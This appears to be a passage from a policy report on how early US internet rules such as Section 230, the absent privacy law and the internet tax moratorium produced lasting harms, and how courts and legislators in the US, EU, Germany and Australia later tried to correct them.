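Rules on minimum ages or addictive features would have been more relevant, but governments mostly did not write any. In 1998, Congress did pass a law that requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Most social networks responded by setting 13 as their minimum age. But research that Felton cites suggests that most adolescents in the United States and Britain join before that age, so a rule that few people enforce may not have helped much.

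### Intimate images and sexual exploitation

Section 230 has a much clearer connection with sexual abuse. *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (Ardia, 2010) describes *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), in which a man posted a fake profile of his former girlfriend with nude photographs, her home and work contact details, and statements that she was interested in sex. She told Yahoo that the profile was fake, and an employee promised to take her complaint to the right department in person. When Yahoo failed to remove the profile, she sued. An appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim. She could continue only because of the employee's promise, so a company that had promised her nothing would have faced no claim.

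Franks (2023) gave Congress other examples in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*. Franks is a law professor who heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against online abuse. In one example, three women sued the classified advertising site Backpage because traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors. They said Backpage had made this easier, for example by removing identifying data from photographs. In 2016 an appeals court treated these practices as a publisher's choices and upheld the dismissal of the case. Danielle Citron, another law professor, has argued since 2009 that online abuse is a civil rights problem because it drives women and minorities out of public life. She and Benjamin Wittes later wrote that "outlandishly broad" readings of Section 230 had protected sites dedicated to abuse.

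Court cases like these show that the harm is real and often severe, but they do not show how common it is. They undercount the harm because many victims never sue.

A notice-and-takedown rule like the one for copyright would probably have helped some victims. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman could use the copyright rule to demand removal of a picture she had taken of herself, but not one her boyfriend had taken. Under the EU directive, Yahoo would have risked losing its exemption once it knew about the profile. The victim would not have had to depend on Yahoo's goodwill, although removal after a complaint does not prevent the first upload or recover copies that other people have saved.

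Section 230 was one gap in the law, and state criminal law had another. Before 2013, hardly any American state had a criminal law specifically against sharing intimate images without consent, so even the person who posted them might face no charge. Federal criminal law did cover images of child abuse throughout, and Section 230 has never limited federal prosecutions. In those cases, money and staff for investigations probably mattered more than the immunity.

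### Personal data

Companies' collection of personal data is well documented. *Intermediary Design Duties* (Sylvain, 2018) cites a *Wall Street Journal* examination of 100 popular Facebook apps, some of which asked for the email addresses, locations and sexual preferences of both users and their friends. Google began to analyse credit card records to show that its advertising led people to buy things in shops. Facebook allowed advertisers to select users by "ethnic affinity", so landlords could hide advertisements for flats from groups they did not want as tenants.

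The damage is harder to value. Many people never notice a loss of privacy, and some are happy to exchange their data for a free service. Losing the chance to rent a flat because of one's race is a more definite harm.

Congress had passed no general privacy law, so collecting personal data would have remained lawful even if Section 230 had been repealed. Websites used fewer outside vendors under the GDPR, which suggests that privacy rules can reduce this collection to some extent. But Europe had data protection laws from 1995 onward, and American companies still built businesses there that relied on personal data. Similar rules in America in the 1990s might have achieved little without a regulator willing to enforce them.

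The Fair Housing Act of 1968 already banned discriminatory housing advertisements in the United States. Section 230 can still complicate enforcement, because a website may argue that the landlord, not the site, is responsible for the advertisement. In 2008 an appeals court partly rejected that defence for Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, because the site itself had written the menu that made users state whether they would live with straight or gay people.

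### How many lawsuits did Section 230 stop?

Ardia studied 184 court decisions issued by September 2009 in cases involving Section 230. Judges held that the law blocked at least one claim in about 60% of them. More than a third of the claims survived the defence, but plaintiffs often lost for other reasons. Defendants won dismissal in 76% of completed cases on any ground, including missed deadlines and suits filed in the wrong court.

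He also tried to estimate what would have happened without Section 230. He sorted the defendants by what they did, such as carrying messages or hosting posts. He used the decisions to see whether each defendant had edited the content or known about it, then applied the older rules for carriers, distributors and publishers. He found that 54.5% of the defendants had done neither, so they probably would not have been liable. Overall, the number of cases in which he predicted no liability under the older rules did not differ significantly from the number that Section 230 blocked (p = 0.081).

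Ardia warns against reading too much into this. Under Section 230 a host's knowledge rarely mattered, so judges had little reason to record it. Some hosts that appear not to have known about the posts may have received complaints, so his test probably underestimates how many would have been liable. He also did not assess whether the posts were unlawful, so some defendants he counted as exposed to liability might still have won.

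A later industry study of 516 cases (Internet Association, 2020) had similar results. It found that Section 230 was the main basis for only 42% of the decisions, and that many claims failed because they were flawed or lacked supporting facts. Goldman (2020), in *Comments on the Internet Association's Empirical Study of Section 230 Cases*, estimates that the study covered fewer than half of the relevant cases. He adds that judges can often dismiss a weak case on several grounds, so their choice of one does not prove that the others would have failed.

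Neither study covers people who never sued. Lawyers have good reason to turn away clients whose claims they know Section 230 will defeat, so the strongest claims against hosts may never have reached court. The studies do suggest that removing the immunity would not have turned most of the existing lawsuits into victories.

Section 230 matters most when a host knows that a post is unlawful and keeps it up. Ardia mentions a dispute over eBay feedback in which both sides had agreed in a settlement that the feedback was defamatory. Both asked eBay in writing to remove it, and a California court held that eBay did not have to. A distributor that knew this much would have been at serious risk of liability under the older rules.

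### What the First Amendment protects

Much harmful content is lawful in the United States regardless of Section 230. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a dead soldier's father could not collect damages from church members who had picketed near his son's funeral with hateful signs. The First Amendment also protects most hateful remarks online, most false claims about health and most posts that glamorise extreme thinness. When the writer of a post cannot be sued for it, the site that hosts it rarely needs Section 230's immunity.

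The First Amendment would not replace Section 230 completely. Goldman (2019), in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment*, argues that the statute gives online services several kinds of extra protection:

- It covers many claims against which the First Amendment is a weak defence or none, including some for negligence and unfair competition.
- It applies fully to advertisements, while false commercial speech gets little or no constitutional protection.
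- It protects a host that knows about unlawful content, which the Constitution does not require.
- It lets judges dismiss many cases before the two sides have to exchange evidence.

Early dismissal saves time as well as legal costs. Ardia found that courts took an average of 279 days to apply Section 230 when they did so before the full exchange of evidence, and 521 days when they waited until afterwards.

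Sharp-Wasserman (2018), in *Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act and the Common Law*, argues that repealing Section 230 would not measurably change online services' legal exposure for defamation. Goldman replies that nobody can know, since Congress passed it before courts had decided enough cases about users' posts. Even if Sharp-Wasserman is right, much of the statute's effect is outside defamation. Intimate images shared without consent are one example. Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing them, so the First Amendment would not have prevented Congress from requiring hosts to remove them after a complaint.

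### Did the immunity also protect product design?

Online services decide what information to ask users for, which posts to recommend and how to make money from the resulting data. Sylvain argues that courts have nonetheless treated them as if they only passed messages along. Courts usually deny immunity only if a service "materially contributes" to what is unlawful, which is hard to show. Sylvain wants judges to look at how a service obtains content from its users and profits from their data, and to reserve immunity for services that only pass messages along.

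*Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), one of the cases Franks cites, involved this kind of claim. A man under a restraining order bought a gun through Armslist, a site for firearms advertisements, and killed his wife and two other people. His stepdaughter argued that the site's design helped buyers avoid background checks by letting them search for only private sellers, who did not have to run the checks. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 blocked her suit.

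Franks calls the result a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when others bear the consequences. She quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who observed in 2003 that precautions cost money and that a service is immune whether or not it takes them. He expected services to choose "the do-nothing option". But large platforms have hired many moderators because abuse drives away users and advertisers. The argument is more convincing for sites such as Backpage, which earned money from the harmful advertisements.

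Supporters of Section 230 reply that if services faced more liability, they would remove lawful speech or stop moderating. There is good reason to expect some over-removal, because a host earns very little from any one user's post and usually saves money by deleting it rather than defending it. Ardia quotes a 2005 *Forbes* article that advised companies with hostile bloggers to "attack the host" by threatening it with a defamation suit. The host would not be liable but might cut off the blogger to avoid the trouble. If hosts gave in to empty threats, they would presumably remove even more when they faced real liability. Goldman adds that changes to the law would hurt small services and help established companies.

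The prediction that services would stop moderating depends more on which liability rule would have applied instead. The risk was serious under the Prodigy ruling. But Congress could have overturned that ruling and still held hosts responsible for unlawful posts they knew about. Services would then have had some reason to avoid examining posts closely, as the Fourth Circuit feared in *Zeran*, but moderating would not by itself have made them publishers.

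Both objections apply less well to claims about design. Armslist could have removed its search option for private sellers without deleting any lawful advertisements. Other features are harder to separate from speech. A social network's recommendations determine which posts people see, so a service that might be liable for recommending harmful posts could stop showing lawful posts on the same subject. The objections therefore support protecting services from many claims over what users write, but not immunity for every feature a company builds.

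The table below matches each harm with the policy choice that seems most responsible for it.

| Harm | Strength of evidence | Policy choice most plausibly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Worse mental health among adolescents | Fairly good for a small average effect; weak for social media as the main cause of the national decline | Few rules on product design and poorly enforced age limits |
| Intimate-image abuse and advertisements for sex trafficking | Strong that serious harm occurs; weaker on how often | Section 230's protection for hosts that know about the content, along with late or missing criminal laws |
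| Defamation and harassment left online after a complaint | Strong in individual cases; total unknown | Section 230 as courts read it after *Zeran* |
| Mass collection of personal data | Very strong that it happens; the cost to people is hard to measure | The lack of a general privacy law |
| Discriminatory targeting of housing advertisements | Strong that advertisers had the tools; weaker on how often they used them | Weak enforcement of existing law, with Section 230 as a possible obstacle |

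## Why were the early choices hard to change?

Some of these harms were known early. Kenneth Zeran's case reached a federal appeals court in 1997. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, told Congress that online companies were not protecting people's data well enough. More than 25 years later, Section 230 still protects most hosts that ignore a complaint, and the United States has no general privacy law.

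Economists use the term "path dependence" when early choices affect how hard later ones are to make and how likely they are. In the extreme case, called lock-in, an arrangement persists because it is too difficult or expensive to leave, even if people would not choose it again. But a rule can also last because people still want it, so its age alone does not prove lock-in.

### The theory and its critics

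Railway track is an example. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways, made his track 4 feet 8½ inches wide because he had used that width for coal carts near Newcastle. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reports that most engineers have since favoured a broader track, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's width. The economist Paul David identified three conditions that lock in an early choice like this. The parts of a system have to fit together, as wheels fit track. Each user gains when others make the same choice. And the investment is expensive to undo. None of Stephenson's equipment is still in use, but each replacement had to fit the equipment already in place.

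Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how a worse technology could win even if everyone chose sensibly. His model relies on increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In one version, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies with these payoffs:

| Number who have already adopted it | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
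|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

In Arthur's example, the first person chooses technology A because it is worth 10 to them and technology B is worth only 4. Each adoption makes A a little better, so the next person chooses it too. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19. B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead, but a person who switches alone gets only 4. In another version, people have different tastes and the early lead depends on luck. Once one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily undo such an outcome.

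David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought QWERTY machines to suit the trained typists, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. The Dvorak keyboard arrived in the 1930s and never caught on. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days.

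*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. It showed that the experiments behind the claims for Dvorak were unreliable, and other studies it cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis extended the argument to lock-in generally. They argued that if people can see that a rival technology will be better, its owner can sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. If switching costs more than it gains, staying put is efficient. True lock-in would require a mistake that people could profitably correct but don't, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that anyone had found one. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also failed to produce lock-in.

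Puffert replies that people choosing a new technology often cannot see which option will turn out better, and by the time they can, it may be too late. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about the typing schools.

Liebowitz and Margolis probably have the stronger argument about keyboards. Their remedy works less well for laws because it depends on someone who owns the better option and can profit from promoting it, and nobody owns a privacy law. Their definition of market failure is also too narrow for legislators. It excludes a rule that nobody could have known was wrong and that now costs too much to replace, but the risk of getting stuck with such a rule is still a reason to think carefully before adopting any rule.

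### Insecure protocols

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, uses the internet's weak security as its example of path dependence. Engineers designed the internet's protocols, the shared rules for exchanging data, when the network served a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were already writing about computer security in the 1970s, but policymakers responded to one incident at a time. The report argues that by the time the internet became commercial, the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

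The main incident they discuss is the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and, by their account, compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day.

The worm is a weak example of a locked-in protocol. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the worm never infected the networks themselves. It got into computers through two software flaws, easily guessed passwords, and a feature that let users move between trusted machines without a password. Programmers at Berkeley had posted repairs for both flaws by the next night, but some vendors had still not supplied theirs a month later. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines, a tenth of the internet, came from applying one university's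 infection rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

The case also doesn't involve light-touch regulation. In 1988 the internet was still a government project, and five federal agencies paid for its main parts, so there was hardly any online industry to regulate. The worm is evidence about early design choices, which in this case were the government's own.

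Bommasani and colleagues' cost figures need correcting. They write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but their next sentence puts losses to consumers at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which is many thousands of times more. The percentages come from the US standards agency NIST, which used losses reported by businesses, not consumers, to estimate that cybercrime cost the country between $168 billion and $770 billion in 2016. The low estimate assumes that the 77% of surveyed businesses that did not respond lost nothing, and the high one assumes that they lost as much as the businesses that responded.

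The high figure looks doubtful because *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate leaves out some indirect costs, such as stolen intellectual property, so the two are not fully comparable. Both cover cybercrime from all causes, including many frauds that a better protocol would not have stopped, so neither measures the cost of the early design choices.

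Internet routing is a better example. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and by default other networks accept these announcements without checking them. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) explains that this allows one network to claim another's addresses falsely, either by accident or to hijack its traffic. To fix this, the holder of the addresses signs a record of which network may announce them, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with it. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that signed records first covered most routes under IPv4, the older and more common address system, on 1 May 2024. By February 2026 the share was 60.3%, but only 26.6% of the points measured supported rejecting false routes (APNIC, *Routing security in APAC*, 2026). Signing takes little effort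 and carries little risk, but a network that starts rejecting routes may cut off its own customers by mistake, so many operators put it off.

Encryption spread across the web much faster. HTTP, the original web protocol, sends pages unencrypted, so others along the route can read or alter them. HTTPS encrypts them. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, report that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. A website can adopt HTTPS without waiting for other sites, and a few browser makers could push the remaining sites to switch by marking unencrypted pages as "Not Secure". This fits Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, since Google had both the means to coordinate the change and an interest in a web that people trusted.

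### Users who would rather everyone left

Social media has strong increasing returns, because people join the networks their friends use. Economists usually measure a product's value by asking what people would need to be paid to give it up. By that measure social media is worth a lot to its users, but the measure covers only the case where everyone else keeps using it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to value four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. The choices could lead to real payments and real deactivations, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. They first considered leaving alone. Then they were to imagine that the researchers had recruited two-thirds of the students at their university and that all those taking part would leave. The averages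 for active users were:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted to leave if the other participants were also leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues measure a platform's value to students in two ways. The usual measure compares using the platform with staying off it while others use it, and by that measure TikTok is worth $55. The second compares using the platform with a world in which it doesn't exist, which gives TikTok a value of −$24. If the campus-wide offer is a fair stand-in for a world without TikTok, a student who stays off it while others use it is $79 worse off than if it did not exist. The equivalent figure for Instagram is $53. When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished did not exist,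 the most common answer was fear of missing out.

Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 46% of Instagram users would. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that including students who did not use TikTok raised the average amount they would pay to $43. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps because some students might just dislike technology companies or seeing others on their phones. Students placed a clearly positive value on map apps.

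Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to quit. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at 45% on average, although those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it. Removing TikTok from one campus for a month is also very different from TikTok not existing at all.

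Even so, the results weaken the argument that social media must be good for its users because they keep using it. They also show a case that Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy does not cover. A rival company can profit by drawing people to a better app, as Facebook did with MySpace users, but it is hard to see who would profit from getting everyone off social media together. This trap comes from the way people use networks, not from light-touch rules, but those rules left companies free to make it worse, for example with features that remind people what they are missing.

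### Reliance on the courts' reading of Section 230

The Supreme Court did not hear a case about the scope of Section 230 until 2023. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had helped the group by recommending its videos. The Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 blocked most of the family's claims. The family responded that Section 230 did not cover recommendations because they were YouTube's own conduct, and the Biden administration partly agreed.

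By then lower courts had followed *Zeran* for a quarter of a century. Google and many other companies warned that a narrower reading would disrupt businesses that depended on the existing one. At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited these warnings and asked whether it would be better to keep the law as it was and leave any change to Congress. Justice Elena Kagan had doubts about Google's position but said that the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet".

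The Court avoided interpreting Section 230. In a related case against Twitter, it ruled on the same day that hosting and recommending such content in the ordinary way did not amount to aiding a terrorist attack. The Gonzalez family's claims looked likely to fail for the same reason, so the Court sent their case back in a three-page opinion. The outcome therefore doesn't show that the Court accepted the reliance argument, though the argument did make several justices visibly reluctant to act.

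Companies and their users had planned around the rule in *Zeran*, so their reliance on it is a fair concern. But this argument for keeping the rule gets stronger each year, whether or not the rule is a good one. If the Supreme Court had reviewed *Zeran* in 1998, far fewer businesses would have been relying on it.

Judges can still reverse an early choice, as they did with sales tax. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. It kept this rule in 1992, partly because mail-order companies had come to rely on it, and online shops later benefited from it. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) the Court overruled both decisions by five votes to four. It cited estimates that the states were losing between $8 billion and $33 billion a year. The case for reversal was easier to make than it is for Section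 230, because the lost revenue was measurable and software had made the tax much simpler to collect.

### The missing privacy law

The White House left privacy to industry in 1997. In a survey published in May 2000, the FTC found that only 20% of a random sample of websites that collected personal data at least partly met four basic standards: telling people about the collection, giving them choices about it, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. Among the most popular sites, 42% did. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law.

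The FTC dropped the request after a change of government. In October 2001 Timothy Muris, whom President George W. Bush had appointed to chair the agency, said it was too early for broad online privacy legislation and promised to spend more on enforcing existing law instead. Muris had some reason to be cautious, because Americans had just received many notices in the mail under a 1999 financial privacy law, and few could understand them. The September 11 attacks three weeks earlier had also changed what Congress wanted to do about personal data.

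The delay made a federal privacy law harder to pass. In 2000 no state had a general privacy law for a federal one to displace. California passed one in 2018, and about 20 states now have one. When a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, California's leaders objected that it would replace stronger state protections. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, shared that concern, and the bill never reached a vote of the full House. A 2024 bill met the same dispute over overriding state laws, and another over whether individuals could sue companies. House Republican leaders opposed it, and the committee cancelled its vote. By late 2026 Congress had not passed a general privacy law.

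The 53–2 vote suggests that most legislators want some law, but they disagree about its terms and now have more to disagree about than in 2000. Companies that profit from personal data also have far more money than they did then to oppose rules they dislike. State laws have filled part of the gap, so Californians lose less from Congress's failure than people in states without a law.

### A three-year tax moratorium

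Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, also sponsored the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. It stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access, and from taxing online commerce in ways that singled it out. States that already taxed access could continue. The ban had a sunset clause that would end it after three years. In the meantime, a 19-member commission was to work out a long-term policy. The commission reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations.

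Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and then several times for shorter periods. It lapsed twice, and Congress revived it both times. In February 2016 Congress made it permanent in a law mostly about customs and trade enforcement. The same law ended the exception for states with older taxes, including Texas, as of mid-2020.

The original argument for banning taxes on internet access was that they might harm a young industry. That clearly no longer applied by 2016, when internet providers were among the largest companies in the country. But letting the ban expire would have allowed a new charge on almost every household's internet bill, and few politicians wanted to be responsible for that. The benefit of the extra revenue would have been spread thinly across state and city budgets. Voters may also prefer not to pay such taxes, in which case the ban survived because it was popular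 rather than because it was hard to change. Either way, the end date did not prompt the policy review it was meant to.

The Supreme Court's physical-presence rule, not the ban, limited states' ability to charge ordinary sales tax on goods bought online, though people often confuse the two.

### A liability shield in a trade agreement

Article 19.17 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, commits all three countries to a version of Section 230. The article has similar exceptions, including for intellectual property and criminal law.

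American negotiators included an article with protections similar to Section 230's in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement while Congress was debating whether to narrow Section 230 at home. In 2019 the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the House committee responsible for the law asked them to leave the article out. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi tried to remove it that December, but the three governments had almost finished negotiating and it stayed in.

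Congress can still amend Section 230 despite the trade agreement, because American courts apply American statutes even where they conflict with it. The agreement also allows laws necessary to protect public morals, and lists the 2018 American law on sex trafficking as an example. Canada joined without passing its own Section 230, because a footnote lets countries comply through existing legal doctrine. The agreement's main effect is that the other members may bring a trade complaint against a country that narrows the protection too far. Opponents of a reform can then present it as a breach of an international commitment.

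### Which choices proved easiest to reverse?

The table ranks the six cases by how much had changed in practice by late 2026, starting with the most reversible.

| Rank | What held the choice in place | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical standards | Encryption now covers nearly all web browsing; routing is only partly repaired |
| 2 | Reliance on court rulings | Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018, but *Zeran* still stands; the sales tax rule fell after 51 years |
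| 3 | Political deadlock over privacy | No general federal law, but about 20 state laws |
| 4 | Users' dependence on each other | People move between platforms, but seldom leave social media together |
| 5 | A trade agreement | Nothing so far |
| 6 | A temporary tax ban | It became permanent and lost its main exception |

The legal rules around a choice were a poor guide to how long it would last. The tax ban began with an expiry date but is now the most firmly fixed of these choices. The web's original protocol has largely gone, even though nobody had legal authority to replace it. Web encryption spread because each site could adopt it alone and a few companies could press the others to follow. Routing is harder to change because an operator takes a risk mostly for the benefit of other networks, and students who want everyone off TikTok can do almost nothing by themselves.

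Privacy ranks above the tax ban because states could still legislate on privacy. Congress failed to pass a privacy law, but California passed its own. The tax ban preempted state law, so a state that disagreed with it could not opt out.

The trade agreement is the hardest of these choices to judge. Leaving is legally easy, since any of the three countries can withdraw on six months' notice, but a country that left to escape one article would lose the rest of the agreement too. The agreement is also much newer than the other choices, and Congress has not yet passed a reform of Section 230 that would test it.

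## What happened when governments and courts acted late?

Legislators and judges revisited several of the early choices, usually about twenty years later, so delay did not make correction impossible. Some corrections worked fairly well, but others barely reduced the harm that prompted them, and one major lawsuit failed because the market had changed by the time a judge ruled.

### Sex trafficking and intimate images

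Congress narrowed Section 230 in response to the 2016 ruling in favour of Backpage. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, passed the House by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018. Under FOSTA, Section 230 no longer protects websites from victims' lawsuits or state prosecutions over certain sex trafficking offences. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

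Federal agents had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law. They relied on older federal laws that Section 230 did not block, including those against money laundering. GAO found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under the aggravated form of FOSTA's new crime. Prosecutors said that the law was still new and that older charges such as racketeering had worked well. One person had sought damages under the same part of FOSTA, and a court had dismissed the case.

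Meanwhile, according to GAO, advertisers had moved to many smaller sites, some of which had gone abroad, where American investigators struggle to get evidence. By 2019 the FBI considered itself much less able to find trafficking victims and their exploiters than before Backpage closed.

Sex workers also lost a way to find and screen clients. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 of them online for the advocacy group Hacking//Hustling in 2020. About 72% said their income had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. People who felt harmed may have been more likely to answer, and the survey cannot separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the seizure of Backpage in the same week. Some lawful speech was lost too when Craigslist closed its whole American personals section in March 2018, before the bill became law, to avoid the risk of liability for what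 a few users might post.

Victims who then sued found that FOSTA's exception was narrow. In *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), people whose child abuse images had circulated on Reddit argued that the company profited from them. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception applies only if the website's own conduct amounts to trafficking, so ignoring trafficking by users is not enough. FOSTA was therefore too narrow to help many victims, even though lawful sites had reason to fear it.

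In 2025 Congress tried a different tool, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process. This requirement is close to the rule that the woman in *Barnes v. Yahoo* needed almost two decades earlier. It gives platforms a specific task instead of a general fear of liability, although the short deadline also encourages them to remove images before checking the request. The FTC enforces the requirement, so victims still depend on an agency having the will and staff to act.

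### Removal deadlines in Germany and the EU

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It required social networks with more than two million registered users in the country to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days. A network that systematically failed to do so faced a fine of up to €50 million.

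Critics predicted mass deletion of lawful posts. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law and Twitter about 11%, so the companies were not deleting everything users reported. These figures do not show how many of the removed posts were lawful, and companies usually checked reported posts against their own rules first. Facebook received far fewer complaints than YouTube or Twitter. The authorities fined it €2 million in 2019 for leaving complaints out of its report, partly because users had trouble finding the right form.

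In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts became less hateful under the law. They also compared German towns and found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for each additional standard deviation of far-right social media use. The effect is small, but researchers seldom find any effect of online rules on crime. Attitudes to refugees did not change, and Jiménez Durán and his colleagues attribute part of the fall in hate crimes to attackers finding it harder to coordinate.

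The EU's early choices limited how Germany could later regulate online platforms. The 2000 directive generally leaves regulation of an online service to the country where it is established, which for Google and Meta is Ireland. In 2022 a court in Cologne held that parts of an expanded NetzDG broke this rule, and in 2023 the EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion about an Austrian law. Germany replaced most of NetzDG in 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took full effect.

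The DSA keeps the conditional exemption for hosts and the ban on general monitoring duties. It adds other duties, such as explaining removals to users and letting them appeal. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Because European hosts had never been immune after a complaint, legislators could add to the existing rule without first removing an immunity.

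Enforcement of the DSA has been uneven. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case within weeks, TikTok suspended the scheme two days later, and by August the company had made a binding promise not to bring it back. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and took two years to issue a fine of €120 million, the first under the DSA. Withdrawing a feature that few people used yet was easier than changing how an established platform worked.

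The DSA has also produced a public database of moderation decisions. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined all 353 million records that eight large social networks submitted in its first 100 days. Many conflicted with the companies' own transparency reports, and X's had the most inconsistencies. Researchers now have far more data than before 2022, but it mostly describes what platforms removed, and little of it measures whether users are safer.

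### Australia's minimum age

Australia went further than requiring moderation. Since 10 December 2025, large social media services there have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Services that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not penalise children or parents. It covers Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, among others, though children can still watch some material without logging in.

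In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has around 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts or old ones they no longer used. The figure shows that platforms can act at scale once a law requires it, but not how many children opened new accounts with a false age, or whether children sleep better or feel less anxious. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has begun a study with Stanford researchers that will follow children and their families over several years, and the law requires an independent review within two years.

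The rule applies to all the main services and all children at once, so it addresses a problem that no single family could solve. Bursztyn and colleagues found that students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok but did not want to leave alone. But the rule works only if most children actually leave. If half a class stays on Snapchat, the other half may feel more excluded than before.

### Juries and product design

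American courts found a way to act without a new statute. In 2017, a car carrying three young men crashed at very high speed shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents sued Snap, arguing that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead because it concerned Snap's own product and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

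Lawyers for thousands of families, schools and states then applied the same reasoning to addictive design. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) covers the first of these cases to reach a jury. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old from California, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters for her depression and body dysmorphia. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. Snapchat and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

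The jurors only had to decide that the apps were a substantial factor in Kaley's problems, not that the apps created them. The defence pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which never listed social media as a cause. Because the verdict concerns one unusually heavy user, it is weak evidence about teenagers in general and does not conflict with the small average effects in the research.

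Design and content are also hard to separate in her case. Kaley testified that she constantly compared herself with others, and most of what she saw was lawful material that other people had posted. An appeals court could decide that infinite scroll is harmful only because of the posts it displays, and that Section 230 therefore covers it.

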